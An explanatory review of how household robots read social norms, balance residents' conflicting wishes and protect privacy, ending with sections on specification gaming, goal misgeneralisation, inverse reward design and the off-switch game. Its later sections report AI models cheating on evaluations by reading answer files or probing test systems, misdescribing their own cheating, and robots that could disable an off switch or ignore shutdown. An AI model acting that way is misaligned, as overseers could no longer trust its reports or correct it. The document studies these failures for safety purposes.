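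Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether models act on norms that nobody mentions. They built 550 simulated scenes in which an ordinary goal can be reached with or without breaking a norm. In one, the agent is visiting a friend who asks for help finding a ball, and the ball is in someone else's bedroom. The researchers ran each scene with no hint, with a general reminder such as "respect others' privacy", and with the specific rule. These are the averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the figure for reaching the goal where it is available:

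| What the model was told | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 67.4% | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The goal and a general reminder | – | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The goal and the specific rule | – | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The models had learned many of these norms but didn't apply them unprompted. They respected private rooms in 0.7% of trials when nobody mentioned privacy and in 71.3% when they were given the rule. The strong privacy scores in *RobotEQ* are therefore less reassuring, because models in that test are asked directly whether an action is proper, and a robot in a home gets no such prompt before it opens a bedroom door.

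The models were better at not interrupting a conversation. When asked to get directions, they avoided interrupting people who were talking in 68.7% of trials, and in 92.7% when given the rule. But the share of trials in which they did so and also got the directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%, even though every scene included someone they could have asked without interrupting.

Giving models more general knowledge about norms barely helped. Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm 21.6% of the time without a hint and 24.5% when it received five entries from a collection of more than 150,000 norms. It followed the norm 67.1% of the time when it instead received a description of the relevant parts of the scene. Similarly, when Fang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 documents on social norms, its score on their computer-generated scenes stayed at about 72.

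Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble identifying which visible details matter than accessing general norms. This is probably right, but some of their descriptions included hints as well as the relevant details. The description for the ball included both the fact that it was in someone else's bedroom and an instruction to consider whether to enter. The finding also seems to conflict with that of Rezaei and colleagues, who attributed errors to reasoning rather than perception. Both findings could be correct if a model can see the bedroom but doesn't recognise that it is relevant to fetching a ball.

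The models in *NormAct* are older than those that lead *LUDIUS*, and newer ones may do better. Several *NormAct* tasks also treat the agent as a person who gets hungry or washes its hands, so the scores may not carry over exactly to a robot. *LUDIUS* tests some unstated expectations under other headings, such as unasked intervention, and its models did much better there than 24.7%. However, their instructions gave them a hint by telling them to be considerate members of the household.

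### When a resident wants something else

A robot may notice everything relevant and still prioritize the wrong thing. Suppose a woman is crouching in tears beside water on the hallway floor. The robot could mop up the water so that nobody slips, or ask her whether she would like company. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) created 8,707 such household scenes, with 59,612 possible actions. Language models generated the scenes and predicted how each person affected would react to each action. The researchers used these predictions to label each action with the value it prioritizes, such as safety, efficiency or privacy.

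Researchers tested ten open models that roboticists use, most of them small. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines). They less often chose actions that protected privacy or sensitive information.

The researchers then told the models which value to prioritise. When this was the value behind a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two values conflicted, it did so only 13% to 25% of the time. The average in these cases was about 20%, roughly what choosing at random would have achieved. A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated its usual choice would have scored zero, so the instruction probably had some effect.

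Han and colleagues give two causes. The models often couldn't tell which value an action served, so they couldn't find the action that matched the request. They also struggled to depart from their usual choice. Even when a model correctly identified the value behind an action, it followed a conflicting request only 16% to 29% of the time.

Training can remove much of the problem. Training one of the smallest models on part of the data raised its success rate on conflicting requests in new scenes from 18% to 78%. But the new scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, and the model improved much less on a separate test of written responses, from 48% to 54%.

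These failures contrast sharply with the 56 out of 57 in *LUDIUS*, where the models were far more capable and the instructions more concrete. "Serve the children first" names an action, whereas the model must infer the action from "prioritise privacy". Nobody has tested the leading models on the abstract requests, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. In the meantime, a resident would be wiser to tell a robot "don't come in when my door is shut" than "respect my privacy".

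### What simulated tests leave out

Han and colleagues designed their scenes as trade-offs with no clearly best action, but most of the other benchmarks favour situations with clear answers. Che and colleagues dropped actions on which their annotators disagreed, and Rezaei and colleagues rejected 58% of their initial cases. The *LUDIUS* team designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome. Favouring clear answers makes scoring reliable, but it removes many of the cases in which a household robot would most need judgement.

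*LUDIUS* can penalise reasonable behaviour. In one episode, the doorbell rings while Arthur has the television on. The accepted response is to turn off the television so that he can answer the door. All six leading models failed because they sent the robot to the door instead, which some households would prefer.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people have more than one favourite action. Ten participants saw 1,800 scenes, each with five reasonable actions, and could choose several if they liked them equally. They chose 2.24 actions per scene on average, and their choices varied widely between them. The researchers selected these ten from 20 volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed most, so ordinary housemates may agree more often. Even so, a robot that chose an action its owner liked could often fail a test that accepts only one answer.

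Simulated residents are also easier for a robot to deal with than real ones. In *LUDIUS*, the simulator identifies the speaker for the robot and pauses while the model runs. A model could take 20 seconds to decide whether to interrupt without missing the right moment, but in a real kitchen that moment would have passed.

Mistakes also don't carry over between episodes, because each episode starts with a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly. A robot that gave away a surprise party on Tuesday would start Thursday with the party still secret and the residents still trusting it. At GPT-6 Astra's overall pass rate, a robot facing 20 situations of this difficulty in a day would get about three wrong. Real residents would remember those mistakes, although most situations at home are easier than the ones tested.

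The social expectations in these tests come from a narrow range of people. Che and colleagues used Chinese annotators and chose videos of Chinese people to reduce cultural bias, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators lacked cultural diversity. The *LUDIUS* week on customs covers a single family.

Some evidence comes from real interactions. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, collected 400 videos of people with robots, along with more than 10,000 annotations of the robots' social errors and successes, the reasons for them and possible corrections. These were tabletop robots made for conversation, and the AI models being tested judge recordings of another robot's behaviour. No published test appears to measure a current model's social judgement while it runs a robot among people in their own home. Figure's trial in 30 rented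 homes came closest, but Figure scored only performance on chores.

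## Whose norms should the robot follow, and what may it observe to learn them?

The people in a home may include children, guests and paid carers as well as the person who bought the robot. They expect different things, so even a robot that judged every situation well would sometimes have to disappoint somebody. To learn what they expect, the robot has to watch them or ask them questions, and some of them never agreed to have it there.

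### How people rank conflicting norms

In a 2019 survey, *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China what a home robot should do when norms conflict. Participants rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| Situation | What the robot could do | United States | China |
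|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| An emergency arises while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| The robot is ordering groceries but lacks information, such as how to pay | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 |

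In the allergy case, both groups preferred a third option, in which the robot quietly tells only the owner. The researchers suggest that Chinese participants were more willing to let the robot do nothing because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously.

People also disagreed within each country. The two countries' average ratings for going straight into the bathroom differed by 0.8, but individual ratings in each country had a standard deviation of about 1.9. A robot could therefore infer little about a particular family from its nationality.

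Participants also answered as the robot's owner, which probably affected their choices. When asked whether a robot that had witnessed an accident should give evidence to an investigator, they preferred, on average, that it do so only if the owner told it to (5.40) rather than always tell the truth (4.71). Someone hurt in the accident might have answered differently.

In *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invited 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 households, to take part with their households in a laboratory furnished like a living room. They tried out a mobile robot and marked where it could go on floor plans of their homes. Some households couldn't agree on which rooms it could enter. In one, a mother suggested sending the robot to check on her children, and her 11-year-old replied that she would tell it to turn off. The mother then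 wondered who should be able to switch it on and off. Six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls. Most participants were white and well educated, and they could only imagine living with the robot.

### Four rules for one dishwasher

Suppose Ana bought the robot and sleeps next to the kitchen. It is 9.40 p.m., and the dishwasher takes 45 minutes. Ben is on a call until 10.30, when Ana goes to bed. Running the machine after the call would move the noise from Ben's call to Ana's bedtime, and running it in the morning would leave them without clean pans at breakfast. Here is what each option might be worth to them:

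| When the dishwasher runs | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| After the call | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| In the morning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the owner decides, the robot starts the machine now and spoils Ben's call. Designers have used versions of this simple rule. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports on a student design for a household robot that acted as an extension of the mother. *COMMET* (2025) describes a robot that recognises when a second person tries to command it during a task, but its language model is instructed to choose what "the user" would prefer. Ownership is a poor guide when the result affects somebody else. Robohub also describes a man who has had a stroke and orders his care robot to bring him junk food against his doctor's advice. If his daughter had bought the robot, the owner's rule would let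 her decide what he eats.

If the person affected decides, Ben can refuse the noise during his call and Ana can refuse it at bedtime, so the dishes wait until morning. The rule works better when one person bears nearly all the consequences, such as when a robot enters a bedroom or moves someone's papers.

If the robot asks both of them, it has to interrupt the call. Ana will probably answer "now" and Ben "later", so the robot will still need a way to decide. But asking may bring up an option the robot hadn't considered, such as Ben moving to another room. The answers also depend on who is listening, since a paid carer may not want to contradict an employer.

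Waiting until morning is the most cautious option because it is the only one that makes nobody worse off. This is reasonable for one night, but as a permanent rule it gives each person a veto. If each person independently objects to an action one time in five, a robot that needs everyone's agreement can act 64% of the time with two people and 33% with five.

The robot could instead add up the values, which favours running the machine after the call. But residents would then have a reason to exaggerate. If Ana claimed that starting now was worth 26 to her, the total for starting now would rise to 6 and the robot would start the machine.

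It makes more sense to divide the decisions by subject. People could decide about their own rooms, bodies and belongings, and residents could agree in advance on shared matters such as noise. Until they do, the robot should choose the action that is easiest to reverse. The owner's preference could break any remaining ties, as long as it doesn't override someone else's safety or privacy.

Reasons can also help a robot settle a disagreement. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a method that gives each option the same starting score s, between 0 and 1, and adds reasons that support or attack it. If E is the total strength of the supporting reasons minus that of the attacking ones, the option's final strength is

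s + (1 − s) · E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive, and s − s · E² / (1 + E²) otherwise.

Suppose s is 0.5, "Ben is on a call" has a strength of 0.8 and "Ana goes to bed soon" has a strength of 0.6. For starting now, E is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which gives 0.48. For waiting, E is 0.2, which gives 0.52, so the robot waits. If Ben hangs up early, his reason no longer applies, so starting now rises to 0.63 and waiting falls to 0.37. The robot then starts the machine without retraining. If two options tie, the robot can ask for more information.

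Unlike adding up unexplained scores, this method lets residents see which reason prevailed. But somebody still has to choose the strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and if Ana's reason had a strength of 0.9, the robot would start during the call. Civit and colleagues illustrated the method with a carer and an older person who disagree during a test of physical frailty.

### What people do and what they think is right

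By observing behaviour, a robot can learn what people usually do (descriptive norms). This can differ from what they think people should do (prescriptive norms), even when nobody ever departs from the usual behaviour.

Suppose Ana has put away the laundry eight times out of the last ten. A robot that takes each basket to the person most likely to deal with it will take every basket to her. Soon its records will show her doing it ten times out of ten, which seems to confirm a pattern that the robot has strengthened. Ana may have complained about the arrangement for years, and it's now harder to change because Ben no longer sees the basket.

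A robot can also make it easier for one resident to control another. Suppose Ben expects Ana to tell him whenever she goes out, and she always does because he gets angry otherwise. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, a robot in a home of two could easily count Ben's demand and Ana's compliance as a norm. If it then reminded Ana to report to Ben, or told him that she had left, it would help him control her. Neither watching for longer nor asking Ana in front of Ben would reveal the problem.

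People already worry about this kind of misuse. One participant in the household study by Li and colleagues asked how anyone would know whether a housemate had left the robot recording so they could listen later.

Designers can reduce the first problem by having the robot separately learn which chores need doing and who does them. It could leave the laundry in a neutral place, or ask both residents how they want to divide the work. The second problem needs a fixed limit, because the robot can't rely on what it has learned from a frightened person. For example, it could refuse to report one adult's movements to another unless the first adult has agreed privately. Someone with dementia may need a different arrangement.

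### Repeating what somebody said

A robot that remembers conversations could pass information between residents. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle information involving several people, lists what matters about a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the conditions for passing it on.

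*CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that passes Barbara's room and overhears her telling someone on the phone that she will sneak out to a party. Later her father, Bill, asks the robot whether it has seen her. If the robot told him her plan, it would be the sender, Bill the recipient, Barbara the subject and the plan the information. Barbara shared the plan on a private call, and the norms of that call allow a friend to know about the party but not her father, so the robot shouldn't tell him.

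Changing one element can change the answer. The robot should pass the message on if Barbara asked it to tell her parents where she was. If she is seven, or isn't home by three in the morning, her safety matters more than the secret. Contextual integrity helps identify these differences but can't settle how much a parent is entitled to know about a teenager, because families disagree about that norm too.

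Refusing to answer can also give a secret away. If the robot says "I can't tell you" only when it knows something, Bill will learn that there is something to know. It would do better to give the same reply whether or not it knows anything, such as "I don't pass on what people say in their rooms, but you could call her." Explanations can also reveal too much. If the robot tells Ana it is waiting for Ben's call with his doctor to end, it has revealed that he is talking to a doctor, when "I'll start it at 10.30" would have been enough.

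Tang and colleagues built software to make such decisions. It classifies a conversation as needing low, moderate or high control, based on the relationship between the speakers, the topic, the mood, the level of detail, the location, the number of listeners and phrases such as "Don't tell anyone this". To provide training data, 174 people rated the privacy of a selection of 58 written scenes. The software chose the right level for 8 of the 12 scenes kept for testing. Always choosing moderate control would have been right for 27 of all 58 scenes, a little under half.

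In a second study, 95 people watched videos of a robot answering questions about what it had heard. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its respect for privacy at 3.66 when it used the software and 1.70 when it revealed everything. Their trust in the robot was also higher with the software, at 2.87 compared with 1.51, but still below the middle of the scale. The researchers didn't test a robot that never repeated anything, so the software may be no better than that. They also left out conversations about abuse, drug use and serious illness, where a mistake could do the most harm.

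Current models have practised related situations in *LUDIUS*, where a robot must keep one resident's secret from another.

### What people object to

People may worry most about the company behind the robot. In a survey for *The robot privacy paradox* (2020), Lutz and Tamó-Larrieux found that respondents were most concerned about how manufacturers protect data, then about privacy between people, and then about physical privacy. But when respondents considered using a robot, the benefits they expected outweighed their concerns. *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (2021), by the same researchers, asked people about a specific fictional robot. This time, people with greater privacy concerns were less inclined to use it. The researchers consider this method more realistic, and the result suggests that people take privacy more seriously when they can picture what a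 robot would do.

In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024), 90 people rated their concern about 12 imagined assistants. They were more concerned about assistants that could reach more of the home, and more concerned still if the assistants could handle objects. One participant objected that a robot able to change floors would leave "no safe place in the house".

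Comfort also varies within families and between situations. *Our business, not the robot's* (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with six families in which parents and children differed in how comfortable they were with a robot collecting and sharing information. In some scenarios, the parents adopted their child's decision. *Is it always watching?* (2025), based on interviews with 19 US users of smart-home devices and chatbots, found that concerns varied widely with what the robot was doing. A single privacy setting for the whole home would therefore suit few people.

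### Watching less without asking more

Questions and cameras burden different people. Answering a robot's question takes attention, but the person who answers usually benefits from the robot's better decision. A camera records everyone in the room, including a guest or carer who gains nothing when the robot learns when to wash the dishes. If the service uses remote operators, a stranger may also be watching.

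The grocery question in the 2019 survey suggests that people would often rather answer a question than have a robot search their records. But they don't want to keep answering. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues thought that having to tell a robot repeatedly not to collect data would be "a little too much". Others wanted the robot to recognise private moments itself and stop recording when, for example, someone is on the phone. To do that, it would still have to detect the call.

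A robot often needs less information than it could collect. To learn a norm about calls, it has to know when people are talking and when the dishwasher is running, but not what anyone says. Talk alone was a useful cue in the office study by Fogarty and colleagues. The robot could also keep counts, such as how many calls passed with and without the dishwasher running, and delete the recordings. But then it couldn't go back to check a new explanation, such as that the caller was wearing headphones.

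Protecting residents' privacy from one another may require the robot to collect more data. Most participants in the household study wanted separate profiles that other users couldn't open, but the robot would have to recognise faces or voices to know whose profile to use. About half the households also wanted to restrict what guests could do with the robot. Some participants suggested unplugging it or getting guests' consent before it operated. A robot that stops observing whenever guests arrive can't learn how the household's norms change around them, so residents would have to state those norms.

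People found physical controls more convincing than gestures. Windl and colleagues collected 86 ways for a robot to show that its sensors or internet connection were off, and 1,720 people rated written descriptions of them. They gave the highest ratings for protecting privacy to covering the camera, detaching the microphone and unplugging the microphone's cable. They gave low ratings to a robot that covered its ears with its hands, perhaps because a microphone can be anywhere on a robot.

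Other safeguards give people more say over what the robot observes. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a prototype that took few photographs, processed data locally where possible, stayed in areas the family had agreed on and had privacy switches. Some participants still found it intrusive. *A contextual architecture for privacy aware robot behavior* proposes letting people state their expectations in ordinary language, which the robot would apply according to the situation. This would allow a rule such as "don't film in the kitchen when my sister is here", but the design is still conceptual.

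Consent also has to continue after the robot arrives. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that changing staff, visiting relatives and residents' cognitive decline complicate an earlier agreement. Some older people feel safer when a robot monitors them, while others refuse even helpful sensing. The paper recommends cautious default settings and simple ways to pause the robot or limit what it senses. A carer on a first shift should be able to use those controls without the owner's password.

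## How do errors in reading a situation compare with specification gaming?

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. For example, a robot that loses a point for every mess it records might turn its camera away from a spill. Turning the camera away because a guest asked it to would not be gaming, since that protects the guest's privacy. Most of the mistakes in earlier sections were context-inference errors, in which the robot pursues what it wrongly believes people want. A resident may find it hard to tell these errors from specification gaming, but the two need different remedies.

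*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates specification gaming with a hypothetical office-cleaning robot. If the robot earned points for an office without messes, it might cover them with something it couldn't see through, or disable its own vision. If it earned points for each mess it cleaned, it might make more messes. Similarly, a hypothetical household robot that earned points for floors with no visible dirt might push crumbs under the rug.

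Real software has done similar things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing boat in a video game that went round in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. The title of a 2020 post by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, points to the difficulty that a system able to find clever ways of doing a chore can also find clever ways of faking it.

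Suppose a robot with a good objective brings tea to a resident who is in bed with back pain. Her door is shut, so the robot concludes that she's asleep and leaves the tea in the hall. In fact, a draught closed the door, and she is awake and can't get up. If the robot learned this, it would knock. The robot with the crumbs already knows where they are, and more facts about the floor wouldn't change what it does.

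### Side effects and goal misgeneralisation

Side effects fall between misreading a situation and specification gaming. A side effect is harm that a robot causes on the way to its goal because its objective doesn't mention that harm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a simulated test in which an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and a box stands in the way. A separate measure subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, where nobody can move it out. Pushing the box into the corner doesn't itself earn the agent any reward, whereas in specification gaming the harmful act increases the reward.

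Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was nearly always at the end of the level, so the agent learned to go there and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere.

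A dishwasher could start during a video call because of any of these failures. The examples here are invented:

| Failure | Why the dishwasher starts during the call | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Context-inference error | The robot tries to keep quiet during calls but mistakes the voice for a television | Better information about the call |
| Side effect | The objective covers clean dishes and delay but not noise | Adding noise to the objective |
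| Goal misgeneralisation | All the calls in training took place behind a closed study door, so the robot learned to be quiet when that door is closed. Tonight's call is in the living room | Training with calls in other rooms |
| Specification gaming | The robot loses points for noise that its own microphone picks up during calls, so it starts the machine and rolls out of earshot | A measure of noise that the robot can't influence |

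A resident would hear the same noise in both cases. To find the cause, an engineer could tell the robot that Ben is on a call in the living room and see whether it waits. Only the robot with the context-inference error would reliably do so.

### Where the fault lies, and whether the score reveals it

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the process went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from the wrong objective. In another class, the objective is right and the system would behave well with perfect beliefs, but poor training data or a limited model leads it to bad decisions. Errors in reading a situation mostly belong to this class. The difference matters to a household because residents can supply facts about themselves, while usually only the manufacturer can change what the robot is built to maximise. The causes can also combine, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic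 Risks* notes that designers can give a system an imperfect goal which then also generalises badly.

A designer who watches only the score will miss specification gaming, because it raises the score. The best measurements come from software agents, not from homes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Some found published solutions online or read the answer from the testing system's files.

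An error in reading a situation can affect the robot's score if the score depends on how people react. The resident with back pain might call out for her tea, and the robot would learn that it was wrong. But she might assume the robot had forgotten and say nothing. A confident mistake may then go unnoticed for months, as in the households that KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover.

Testers can make cheating easier to catch by setting traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into computer tasks, so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one. Amodei and colleagues had suggested such "trip wires" ten years earlier, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might see through them. A tester of cleaning robots could leave one corner of a rug loose and later check whether the robot had swept dirt under it.

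### Whether a more capable robot does better

More capable robots should make fewer errors in reading a situation, because they are better at telling, for example, a meeting from a television. Newer models do much better on *LUDIUS* than older ones.

When the goal is wrong, the effect can be the opposite. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works and a learned model of what is rewarding. If the learned reward is biased, a better model of the world can make the system's behaviour worse, because it plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a robot that wants clean-looking floors might leave some crumbs in view at first, but hide them all as it becomes more skilful.

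Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. So far the evidence is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with fixed limits and checks whether they try to exceed them. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. This suggests manufacturers can influence how often a robot cheats, although a rare cheat by a capable robot may be harder to spot.

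### Whether asking and correcting help

Asking a question works well against a context-inference error because the resident knows the fact that the robot lacks. "Are you awake?" would have got the tea delivered, though not if she had been asleep. The robot with the crumbs has no reason to ask, because its objective doesn't depend on the answer, and asking "May I put these under the rug?" would only draw attention to the crumbs.

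People could question the robot instead, but AISI found models' answers about their own conduct unreliable. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that the models may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood what the rules permitted.

One correction can fix a context-inference error if the robot works out which feature of the situation mattered, though this is often difficult. If a resident says "I wasn't asleep, it was the draught", the robot can treat a closed door in windy weather as weaker evidence that someone is sleeping. A correction aimed at specification gaming tends to close one loophole and leave the rest. If the manufacturer adds a penalty for crumbs under rugs, the robot can still sweep them behind the sofa.

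Kouremetis measured something like this. Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately, then adding a list of banned behaviour and the threat of failing, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more after some instructions than before. The remaining attempts shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system.

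Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. These were software agents, but robot makers also pool experience from many machines, and they would probably do better to remove recordings of cheats from the pool than to label them as mistakes.

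### Treating the objective as evidence

Asking questions seems unable to prevent specification gaming, because the robot takes its objective as final. The robot could instead treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues use the term "inverse reward design" for the problem of inferring the intended reward function from the written one. They assume that designers test a reward function in some setting and tend to keep one that produces good behaviour there.

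Let w̃ stand for the weights that the designer wrote down, w\* for the weights that express what the designer really wants, and M̃ for the test setting. Then

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · expected true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

As in inverse reinforcement learning, a higher β means the robot assumes fewer mistakes, but here the mistakes are the designer's. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the probability of each possible w\*.

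Suppose a designer tests a mopping robot in a flat with bare floors and writes a reward that doesn't mention rugs. The robot then arrives in a home with a silk rug, starting with a 0.5 probability that wetting rugs is bad. A reward that penalised wet rugs would have produced the same behaviour in the test flat, so the robot can't infer anything from the omission, and its probability stays at 0.5.

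Now suppose the test flat did have a rug. If wetting it was bad, leaving out the penalty made the result 3 points worse. If wetting it was fine, leaving out the penalty made the result 1 point better, because the robot also cleaned the rug. With β = 1 and only these two rewards to choose from, the designer leaves out the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.05 if wet rugs are bad and e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73 if they're fine. The robot's belief that they're bad therefore falls to about 0.06. An omission is informative only if the designer had a chance to notice it, just as an unbroken vase is informative only if people had a chance to break it.

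At a belief of 0.5, the robot has a reason to go round the rug or ask about it. Averaging over the possible rewards wouldn't necessarily make it careful, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route with the best result under the worst of the plausible rewards. Such a robot also needs a neutral outcome to compare with, and in their experiments the average behaviour in the test setting worked best.

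"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method it is named for in simulated landscapes. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the reward literally might drive across the lava, because nobody had written a penalty for it. The robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it.

In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. This imitates specification gaming, where a measure that used to track success stops doing so. The robot couldn't determine which sensor the designer had meant it to rely on, so it went to the target that both sensors identified. For the robot with the crumbs, "no visible dirt" and "no dirt" would correspond to the two sensors. Both fit everything the designer saw in testing, so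 the robot should satisfy both by picking up the crumbs.

The results were worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. Household robots also label what they see before they plan, so they could have the same weakness. The cautious planning has a drawback too, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. The method also can't be expected to work unless the robot's list of possible rewards includes one close to the true reward.

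### The off-switch argument, with numbers

A robot can also learn about its objective from residents while it works. Researchers model this as an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the robot both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses such a game to examine whether a robot would let somebody switch it off.

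The robot has three options. It can act in a way that bypasses the person, it can announce its plan and let the person either allow it or press the switch, or it can switch itself off. If the action has value U to the person, bypassing them yields U, while switching off yields 0. Letting them decide yields U if they allow the action and 0 if they press the switch. A rational person allows it only when U is positive, so the robot gains

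Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)

compared with its next best option. Take the dishwasher again, worth 10 if running it is welcome and −30 if it isn't, and a robot that thinks it 80% likely to be welcome. Starting the machine without giving anyone a chance to stop it is worth 2, as in the earlier calculations. Letting a resident decide is worth 8, because the bad outcome never happens. The gain of 6 is the value of the resident's information. A press of the switch works like the answer "no", except that the game has no penalty for the interruption.

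Real people make mistakes, which changes the result when the robot is very sure of itself. The last column assumes that the resident makes the wrong choice one time in ten:

| Robot's belief that the dishwasher is welcome | Bypass the resident | Let a resident who never errs decide | Let a resident who errs one time in ten decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
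| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the resident sometimes makes mistakes, the robot should bypass them once its belief that its action is right exceeds about 0.96, because it then calculates that a mistaken press of the off switch is more likely than a mistaken action. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

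The model also shows why designers can't simply make a robot very unsure. An underconfident robot defers more than it should and gets less done, and the loss grows with the number of things it could do. The most useful robot has exactly as much uncertainty as the evidence justifies. The game leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if such ways exist, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. The game also includes only one person, so it doesn't cover whose press counts when Ana wants the robot on and Ben wants it off.

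### When the robot is confidently wrong

The argument depends on the robot's beliefs being accurate. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the dishwasher is welcome, when the real chance is 50%. A resident presses the switch. If the resident errs one time in ten, the robot's belief should fall from 0.99 to 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92. The robot still estimates that continuing is worth about 6.7, so it treats the press as a slip and continues. If its belief had started at 0.80, the press would have lowered it to 0.31 and the robot would have stopped.

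In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed the trade-off between following people's orders and acting on their inferred preferences. When people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. For example, a resident who says "vacuum the hall" may have forgotten that the baby is asleep. But the robot performs worse if it is wrong about which features people care about or how reliably they choose. Milli and colleagues therefore studied how a robot could detect that its model is wrong. As a middle ground, they suggest that robots decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

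Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that this may not be enough, using an example with a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe one is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. In one robot out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so that the −50 becomes 54. Whatever the faulty robot learns about the user, it values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to both the safe one and shutting down. In 5% of cases, a faulty robot meets a user whom the action harms. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the maximum gain of 2 points for any user.

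A shutdown command helps only if it is wired in so that the robot must obey it. A faulty robot ignores an ordinary command because it calculates no benefit from following it. With a wired-in command, the person can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. Working robots take the safe action and earn 1, while faulty ones ignore the first order but have to obey the second. The average across all robots is 0.9.

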